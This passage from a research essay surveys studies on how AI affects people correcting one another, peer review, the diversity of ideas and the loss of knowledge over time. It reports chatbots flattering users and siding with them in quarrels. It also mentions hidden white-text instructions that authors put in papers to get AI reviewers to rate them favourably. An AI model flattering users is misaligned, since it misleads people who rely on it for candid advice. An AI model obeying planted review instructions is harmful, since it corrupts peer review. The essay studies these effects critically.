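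Firms could protect training by reserving some work for juniors to do without AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates a firm that gives juniors a fifth of the work its AI tool can't do. By 2035 their skill reaches 0.48 on the model's scale, compared with 0.39 if no work is reserved, but the quality of some work suffers every year. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's output has little reason to accept that loss of quality.

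Another option is to have juniors check the AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible career in customer service that moves from answering calls to handling difficult cases, judging quality, designing AI conversations and then supervising operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay to redesign jobs this way or just hire fewer juniors. Checking is also hard for someone who has never done the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind in working out why code fails, so juniors who start by checking would still need someone experienced to tell them what they had missed.

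## Whether people still correct one another

People correct one another's behaviour as well as their work, often without being asked. Suppose the man with the beans leaves dirty pots in the sink for days, until his flatmate shouts at him. He complains to their next-door neighbour, who has seen the sink and tells him the flatmate has a point. He may argue, but she knows things he left out of his story, and next week she will probably ask whether he has apologised.

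A man who has quarrelled with his flatmate over unwashed pots might describe the quarrel to a chatbot, which then has only his side of it. The chatbot could prompt him to describe the flatmate's view, but companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A sycophantic reply might excuse him because he was tired and deserved some patience. He would then have talked the quarrel through without getting a reason to wash the pots.

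### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. In the first set of 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct in 39% of cases. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher. Its chart suggests that this means percentage points, which would put the models' rate at nearly 90%.

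Strangers vote on answers at Stack Overflow, and on one Reddit forum they vote on who is in the wrong in personal disputes. Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' responses supported the writer in 51% of these cases. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

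The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues compared models' answers to general questions with popular Reddit comments and answers from professional advice columnists. Reddit is a harsh standard, because strangers lose nothing by being blunt. The comparison shows that models are more indulgent than these commenters and columnists, but a close friend might be just as indulgent as a model.

Models can judge someone's conduct more harshly when they aren't replying to that person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models judge the same conduct twice, once as an independent assessment and once in a direct reply to the user. In the direct replies, verdicts shifted from blaming the user to clearing them at rates ranging from 27.7% for Claude to 46.3% for Meta's Llama.

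### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

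The supportive replies had the same effect when the researchers said a person had written them. So a friend who always takes your side could do as much harm as a chatbot. But most people have several friends, and one of them may disagree.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without AI, so we can't tell from them whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. The two papers measured different outcomes, but together they suggest that much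 of the gap between the flattered and criticized groups comes from the benefit of criticism. If so, people lose that benefit when a chatbot's neutral reply replaces a friend's frank criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. People with the sycophantic version came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice than people with the neutral version did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

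In a shorter experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. The effect was small, but it matters for correction because people who feel this way have less reason to raise the problem with someone who might correct them.

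*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are more encouraging. The study gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to no chatbot.

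The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it made people's choices less extreme. Those leaning towards a higher choice came down by 0.113 standard deviations, and those leaning lower went up by 0.103. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed by

0.113 + 0.103 = 0.216

standard deviations. When 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen it.

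Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for some flattery and still learn from the facts and arguments that come with it. That is plausible for investments, where a chatbot can supply useful facts. It is less reassuring for quarrels, because perhaps only the flatmate or the neighbour knows the fact that would change the man's mind.

### Whether newer models flatter less

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024.

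*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found faster progress on a broader set of faults. It checked 26 models for flattery and deference, and for behaviour such as passing as human or posing as a replacement for friends. The best model available in April 2026 failed 27.2% of checks. By September, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8%, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. These rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose or rewrote messages that had caused earlier models to fail.

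The best figures on real conversations come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users wanted advice about their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Anthropic then trained Claude on invented examples of users pushing back. In a test based on earlier failures, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude graded the conversations, and the company can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

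Ghosh and colleagues argue that the question-and-answer format hides from users that they can dispute a reply. Users still pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations. But winning an argument with a chatbot means little if the chatbot gives way too easily. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a small OpenAI model with a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. The model's accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy before agreement.

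Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss public policy with different versions of the model. People found the more accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. But they didn't rate the especially flattering versions above the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy slightly less useful. Companies therefore seem to have little reason to add flattery, but they may lose some goodwill by removing the flattery already there.

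### Changing minds that friends leave alone

Friends are also poor at correcting a belief they share. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The same researchers have since repeated the experiment and tried to find out why it works. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), each participant described a theory and the evidence for it. An AI model summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a conversation with a chatbot. In one experiment, ratings fell by 14.6 points after the chatbot argued against the theory, and by 1.4 points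 after it discussed an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side.

In another experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

- Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference.
- Presenting the conversation as a debate also made no clear difference.
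- Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument cut the fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8.

A single message answering the person's own reasons worked nearly as well as a whole conversation. Costello and colleagues infer that people might be as persuasive as AI if they had the same evidence available. Few people have it, because a believer may cite the melting point of steel and then a disputed photograph.

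The effect did not clearly depend on how many friends and relatives shared the belief. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives shared it most widely, ratings still fell by 7.3 points more than in the comparison group. Acquaintances are unlikely to correct these people, so the chatbot may be providing a correction they would not otherwise get.

The researchers had instructed this chatbot to disagree, though, and had recruited people to talk to it. An ordinary chatbot may not disagree with someone who asks it for more evidence that the moon landings were fake. The researchers also followed only the people who chatted, so the experiments don't show whether friends who share the belief hear the evidence against it.

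### Scientists and their referees

Science relies on people telling colleagues when they are wrong. James Evans, one of the defenders of AI as a cultural technology, has also helped produce worrying evidence about how scientists use it. He, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li studied 41.3 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists.

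Hao and colleagues measured engagement by how often papers that cited the same research also cited one another. If ten laboratories build on the same paper about batteries and cite each other, they are probably comparing results, and one may notice that another's look wrong. Mistakes are easier to miss if all ten cite only the original paper.

The measure is indirect, because citations can express praise or courtesy as well as criticism. A popular AI method may also attract chemists and geologists who have no reason to read one another's work. Most of the papers are older than ChatGPT, and the study counts decades of machine learning as AI. The study is good evidence that scientists engage less with one another's work in AI-based research, but it doesn't show that chatbots made them stop checking it.

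Peer review provides more direct evidence. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks a few specialists to look for faults. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and among reviewers who were less likely to respond to authors' replies. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that 21% of reviews for the next ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Such software makes mistakes, and AI researchers probably use chatbots more than most scientists do.

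Some authors have taken advantage of reviewers who use AI instead of reading the paper themselves. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page, for AI systems to review them favourably.

AI can also make reviewers more thorough. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on more than 20,000 reviews at the 2025 ICLR conference (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). An AI system privately pointed out comments that were vague, rude or apparently mistaken, and left reviewers to decide what to do. Of those who received this feedback, 27% revised their reviews. Discussions between authors and reviewers were also longer than in the comparison group. Reviewers still had to read the papers and answer the authors, so the AI added to the exchange between them.

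### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, AI can now completely take over the search for errors. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, according to the announcement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

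Human referees are slower and less reliable. In 1998 another mathematician produced a counterexample to a result that the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky had published with a colleague. Voevodsky did not find the mistake in his proof until 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

But mathematicians learn by looking for errors. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, Nicholas Katz, one of the referees, kept sending him questions until Wiles found one he could not answer. Wiles spent a year repairing the gap, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and the technique they developed is now a standard tool in number theory. If a proof has already been checked, people have no reason to ask questions like Katz's unless they want to understand it.

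Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of September 2026. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They say solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Before AI, whoever found a proof usually had to understand it and could then explain it to others.

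Some mathematicians have begun reworking AI results. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned how long a computer must take to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. The proof came with a computer check, so nobody needed to correct it, but researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Outside researchers have also re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a version of the Riemann proof only 76,000 lines long appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Someone reading a line a second could finish it in less than three days, but would still be far from understanding why the hypothesis is true.

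This looks like the social feedback loop, except that in the second step people respond to a proof by making it shorter or clearer. Others can then learn the revised version. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people kept a machine's strategy only if they could learn it from one another, which suggests why clearer proofs matter. But simplifying somebody else's proof has usually earned less credit than finding the first one, while finding a mistake in a famous proof could establish a young mathematician's reputation.

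William Thurston, another Fields medallist, described what can happen when answers arrive too quickly. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalls that in the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and within a few years most of them had left, although plenty of good questions remained. He decided that his colleagues had wanted ways of thinking more than answers. In his next subject he worked much harder to explain his methods, and other people stayed to work on it with him.

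## Whether ideas and language become more alike

People can select or combine ideas only if the ideas differ, whether they are recipes, arguments or tools. For example, once researchers had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, other people could choose the clearest one because the versions differed. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, quote John Stuart Mill's advice to hear "persons of every variety of opinion". They also cite work by Hong and Page, in which groups of people who approach problems differently outperform groups of the ablest individuals.

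### Better work from each person, a worse best idea

Suppose ten people each invent a soup, and a village will cook the best one for years. Working alone, each person is equally likely to produce a soup worth anything from 0 to 10 points, so the average is 5. With an AI's help, each soup is worth between 5 and 8 points and the average is 6.5. Everyone has a good reason to use the AI. But if *n* soups are equally likely to fall anywhere between *low* and *high*, the best of them will on average score

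*low* + (*high* − *low*) × *n*/(*n* + 1)

This comes to 9.1 for ten people working alone and 7.7 with the AI. So the village ends up with a worse soup, even though each person can expect to make a better one.

The result depends on the numbers. If the AI's help produced soups worth between 6 and 10 points, the best would average 9.6 and the village would gain. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found a gain of this kind. They compared 200 ideas for cheap products from business students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. Young Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, and its ideas varied in quality about as much as the students' did.

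But GPT-4's ideas were much more similar in content. A company looking for a single product to sell may not mind. Similarity matters more to a community that builds on its inventions, because ten kinds of desk stand give it less to combine than a desk stand, a folding shoe and a strap for water bottles. In Henrich's model, too, a skill improves only because some people's copies differ from the original.

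### Stories that start from the same idea

Access to AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also made the stories more alike, according to *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote unaided, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

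Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers. They also scored 9.0% higher for usefulness, measured as how well they suited their readers and how well they might do as a book. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

To compare the stories, Doshi and Hauser converted each one into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.9 points among writers offered one idea and 0.7 among those offered five. The scores for unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

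Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. The writers did not see one another's stories. In a writing class, a student who heard a classmate read out a plot like hers would probably change her own.

### Later experiments and newer models

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies. People who used AI did 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks than people who didn't, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. The variety figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's. Leaving out the most extreme comparison reduces the variety figure to 0.66.

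The differences are larger when AI writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added about two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 essay. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies compare text written by AI alone with text written by people alone. Such comparisons can't show what happens when someone rewrites the AI's draft.

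Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, recorded such rewriting every five seconds. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote advertisements for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The AI's first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". On measures of content and style, these drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the versions people submitted. Editing restored much of the variety, but the final versions were still more alike than those written without AI.

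Jo and Raghavan also promised some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. Among people who wrote advertisements with AI, those offered the originality bonus produced more varied work. They still used the AI but copied less of its text. In the smaller trial, where people wrote stories, the difference could be due to chance. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more, so practice with these tools may not solve the problem.

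Stronger models still produce similar stories when they write alone. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and stories that people had posted in reply. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given the same prompts. Software picked which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third, and its choices matched those of human judges 82% of the time.

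Given a story by a person, the software rated a model's story as more similar to it than another person's story about 69% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel infer that the leading models write something close to an average human story. Such a story resembles many people's stories a little, while people's stories differ from one another in many ways.

### Twenty-seven models and a web search

Chatbots also affect which facts people come across. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of information in replies from 27 models. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop. Software split the replies into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

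The researchers then borrowed a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of all claims that belong to one group, and Σ means adding up over every group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, *D* is 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, *D* is only about 1.2, because a user would nearly always get the same claim.

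Every model scored lower for variety than a collection of up to 40 pages from a Google search. The search pages averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621, so the search pages were 18.7% more varied. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), which announced the study in September, instead describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than the search pages. The correct figure for that comparison is about 16%. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers captured less of the variety in the search results than in the models' replies.

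The study also found that variety rose over about three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with one of the biggest increases in GPT-5. Models gave more varied information when they consulted web pages before replying than when they didn't. Larger models, however, gave less varied information than smaller ones. On topics from particular countries, the models' answers often reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition, and never clearly reflected the local edition more, although the researchers asked only in English.

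These figures describe what is available, but a typical user sees very little of it. Few people read 40 pages about the Falklands War, and someone who reads only the top result may learn less than someone who asks a chatbot three follow-up questions. The score counts false claims as well as true ones. The more serious concern is that a thousand people who get much the same summary will have less to tell one another than if they had each read a few different pages.

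GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but newer research supports the same conclusion. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often give only a few standard answers to questions that have many valid ones.

### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech rather than writing because people who write with a chatbot may paste in its words without adopting them. The July 2026 version covers 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, which they chose with software that separates unscripted conversation from reading aloud.

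The researchers first had OpenAI's models polish thousands of texts written by people and noted which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list, along with words such as "showcase" and "intricacies". They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and weighted their frequencies so that the combination closely matched the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The same combination after the release served as the estimate.

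Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the estimate. In business podcasts it was 31% higher, and in sports podcasts slightly lower. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, though many of these changes were too small to be sure of. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, which is evidence against the possibility that ChatGPT was following a trend that had already begun.

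They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two names, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other, so people pick up words from a chatbot much as they do from another person.

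People can change their wording without changing their opinions. They can pick up a chatbot's words without noticing, which makes it more plausible that they also absorb its opinions unnoticed, but doesn't show that they do. Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment that provides stronger evidence. People wrote about social media with an AI assistant designed to favour or oppose it, and their own opinions moved towards the assistant's. An ordinary chatbot may not favour one side so consistently.

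Yakura and colleagues did not show that people's vocabulary had shrunk. The words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. By the last months of the study, "delve" had fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. OpenAI's newer models use it less, and Yakura and colleagues think speakers also began to avoid it once it was known as a sign of AI. If so, people were still correcting one another's language, perhaps by making fun of it. In *Role Reversals*, published in Communications of the ACM, Yakura warns that "humans could lose language diversity", while Levin Brinkmann, another of the researchers, expects "a co-evolution" of people and AI.

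### Whether people reason more alike

Sourati and colleagues think the convergence goes beyond wording to opinions and ways of reasoning. They give the example of Native American children from the Menominee tribe, who often group animals by how they live together, such as in a shared habitat. European-American children tend to group them by biological type. Neither method is wrong, and a class that knows both will notice more about animals.

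They argue that people come to reason alike as millions of them accept suggestions from the same few language models. In this account, the models first learn the patterns most common in their training text, which over-represents English speakers and rich countries. Developers then reward the models for correct answers and clear, step-by-step explanations, which leaves less room for intuition or unusual approaches. Users often accept a suggestion that seems good enough instead of working out their own.

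Good evidence supports the early steps. When people guess how many beans are in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so the average can be close to the truth. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which language models gave nearly uniform answers to such questions. Asking a model a hundred times therefore can't replace asking a hundred people, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

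The final step has much weaker support. The experiments Sourati and colleagues cite show that people produce more similar ideas while using AI, and that an opinionated assistant can change their views. None lasted long enough to show whether people reason more alike when working without AI. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge this and call for long-term studies.

### Schools, print and broadcasting

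Defenders of AI can reply that people have grown more alike before. Schools teach a standard language, printers standardized spelling, and millions of people once watched the same evening news. Much of this was useful. Sourati and colleagues accept that a shared standard makes it easier to work together and can reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect.

They answer that a pupil has to apply what a school or book teaches, and adapts it in the process, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning. This is true of someone who asks for a complete essay, but less true of someone who asks for an explanation and then writes the essay herself, as many of the students at Middlebury did.

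Yakura and colleagues find a closer parallel in early broadcasting, where a few sources also reached a huge audience. But viewers knew that their neighbours had seen the same programme, and could argue about it with them the next day. Two people who get the same plot from a chatbot may never find out, and if they don't know the idea is common, they have no reason to look for another.

### Asking for variety

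If the problem lies in the models, users might solve it by choosing a different model or asking in a different way. Terwiesch and colleagues compared sets of 100 product ideas, scoring each set as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas:

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Business students | 0.773 |
| A mix of models from four companies | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.756 |
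| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.679 |
| The original GPT-4 (2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.495 |

The mix was about as varied as the students' ideas, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini repeatedly proposed desk organisers. Variety also rose when the researchers asked a model to think as a particular person, such as a nursing student on night shifts, or to meet an odd requirement, such as folding flat into an envelope.

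These remedies don't work everywhere. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to make their stories more varied. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that a model could not reproduce the variety of metaphors written by a group of people, even when given each writer's age, education, politics and other details. Switching between models may not help much either, since *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that different models produce similar work.

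A more practical difficulty is that someone has to want the variety. A manager collecting a hundred ideas has a reason to mix models and invent odd requirements, but a person who needs one idea for a birthday present does not, because an unusual request mostly benefits other people. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's ideas became much less varied when they asked for each one in a separate session. This is close to what happens when a hundred people each ask a chatbot the same question in private.

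### Narrowing outside experiments

Machines can also add ideas that nobody had thought of, as they did in Go. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* studied people who make pictures and found that, after the release of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, those who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. A small group of users supplied most of the new ideas at first, but the contributors became more varied over time. People who take up AI early may be unusually inventive anyway, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

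Other evidence from everyday life points towards narrowing. *AI and jobs* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. Their play improved, but they converged on similar openings. Professional Go players also converged on similar corner patterns. Some of this convergence is harmless, because the AI finds the strongest move in both games. Stories have no strongest opening sentence, so a similar convergence among writers would be harder to defend. It would also be harder to measure, because we can't fully know what stories people would have written without AI.

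The podcasts are the best evidence that a chatbot has changed how people express themselves outside a laboratory, and they show a change in a few dozen words, some of it temporary. No comparable study has found that a whole population has narrowed its range of ideas. The experiments suggest that this could happen, but most last less than an hour, and their participants can't notice that others are producing the same thing. Podcast listeners could hear "delve" often enough to tire of it. A borrowed plot or line of argument is much harder to recognise, so it may spread further before anyone objects.

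## Whether losses would build on themselves

When a group loses some of its knowledge, that loss may cause further losses, because people who have learned less have less to teach and AI models learn largely from what people write. No study of AI has run long enough to show whether this has begun. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models, which can show the conditions under which losses would build on themselves but can't prove that knowledge is declining.

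### Rogers' paradox

One of these models comes from Rogers (1988). In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, he tested the common belief that a species must be better off once it has evolved the ability to learn from others. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which could either find things out for itself or copy another snerdwump.

A fishing village can illustrate the model. The fish gather in one part of the bay and have a 1 in 10 chance of moving between seasons. Some villagers search for the fish and always find them. Their catch is worth 1 and searching uses up 0.3 of that, so they keep 0.7. Others pick a person at random and go where that person fished last season. Copying uses up none of the catch, but they catch nothing if the fish have moved or if the person they copied was already in the wrong place.

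If *p* is the share of villagers who copy, a copier's average catch is

0.9(1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.9*p*)

The first copier averages 0.9, because everyone he might copy has searched. Searchers average only 0.7, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers more often copy other copiers, whose information may be several seasons old. When half the village copies, a copier averages 0.82. When about 74% copy, a copier averages the same 0.7 as a searcher, and copying stops spreading.

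The village now averages 0.7 per person, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This result is called Rogers' paradox. Each copier saves the effort of searching, but leaves the village with one fewer fresh search for others to copy.

Making copying easier doesn't raise the average. If copying used up a tenth of the value of a copier's catch, about 61% of villagers would copy. If it used up nothing, the share would rise to 74%, but the average would still be 0.7. Chatbots make copying easier, so in this model they would lead more people to copy without making the group better off. Making searching easier would raise the average, to 0.8 if a search used up 0.2.

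People have gained a great deal from learning from one another, so the model must leave something out. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) models people who copy first, then find out for themselves if the copied answer fails. In the simulations in *Model 18*, an online tutorial on Rogers' model, these learners almost take over the population. Suppose everyone in the village learns this way, and anyone who copies and finds no fish still has time to search. Copying works in nine seasons out of ten. In the tenth, everyone has to search, which reduces that season's benefit from 1 to 0.7, so the average benefit is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97.

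This works only if checking is easy. In a village of checkers, someone who copies and never checks averages 0.9. If checking lowers a villager's return by more than 0.07 a season, the villager does better to stop checking and rely on the neighbours who still do. A fisher can see an empty net, but someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out for thirty years. Enquist and colleagues found that their strategy also fails when copying is very inaccurate or the world changes very fast.

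Specialisation can also resolve the paradox. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, social learning raises the group's average when people combine copying with their own learning and can specialise. One villager might track the fish while another watches the weather, and each could copy the other.

### Learning from a machine that learns from people

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to the model. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best way to behave has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who try to find it for themselves succeed about 63% of the time, after allowing for a penalty for trying. People who behave in the best way are more likely to survive, and newcomers inherit the survivors' way of learning.

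The AI in the simulation learns from everyone at once, so if 58% of people have the right answer, it gives the right answer 58% of the time. People can consult it without effort, yet the group ended up knowing no more than when everyone learned alone. Collins and colleagues then made learning from other people take more effort or made it less reliable, which increased the AI's advantage, and the result was the same.

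They also tried several remedies. Withholding the AI whenever people would do better alone greatly reduced its use but didn't increase what the group knew. Letting people reject an answer and then find out for themselves did increase it, because people who replaced a wrong answer brought new information into the group. The gain was smaller when the world changed quickly. An AI that could learn directly from the world also helped a great deal if it usually succeeded. If it often failed, the group ended up knowing less, unless people checked its answers.

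In a further simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of finding something out by a tenth, so after ten uses it was about 35% of what it had been. The group then settled at a lower level of knowledge, even with checking. But when people could also learn from one another, they gradually went back to doing so, even though it took more resources, and the group's knowledge stayed high.

That recovery may be too optimistic. The simulated people didn't have to notice that they were losing their skills, because those who chose badly were less likely to survive and pass on their habits. Real users who lose a skill can keep using a chatbot for decades. But the loss of a tenth per use is an assumption, and a high one. Studies of doctors who look for polyps have had mixed results. In Poland, doctors working without AI found growths less often after their centres had introduced it, but the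 Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill.

### When AI learns from AI

AI models also increasingly learn from text that other AI models wrote, a possible source of decline that Collins and colleagues left out. If developers repeatedly train new models on earlier models' output, rare words and facts tend to disappear first. Researchers call this model collapse.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss with a very simple language model that counts which words follow one another. The first version learned from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later version learned from a mixture of the previous version's output and fresh passages from the book. After 12 generations, the training text contained these shares of the rarer words it had started with:

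| What each new version learned from | Rarer words left |
|---|---|
| Only the previous version's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All the text from earlier generations | 100% |

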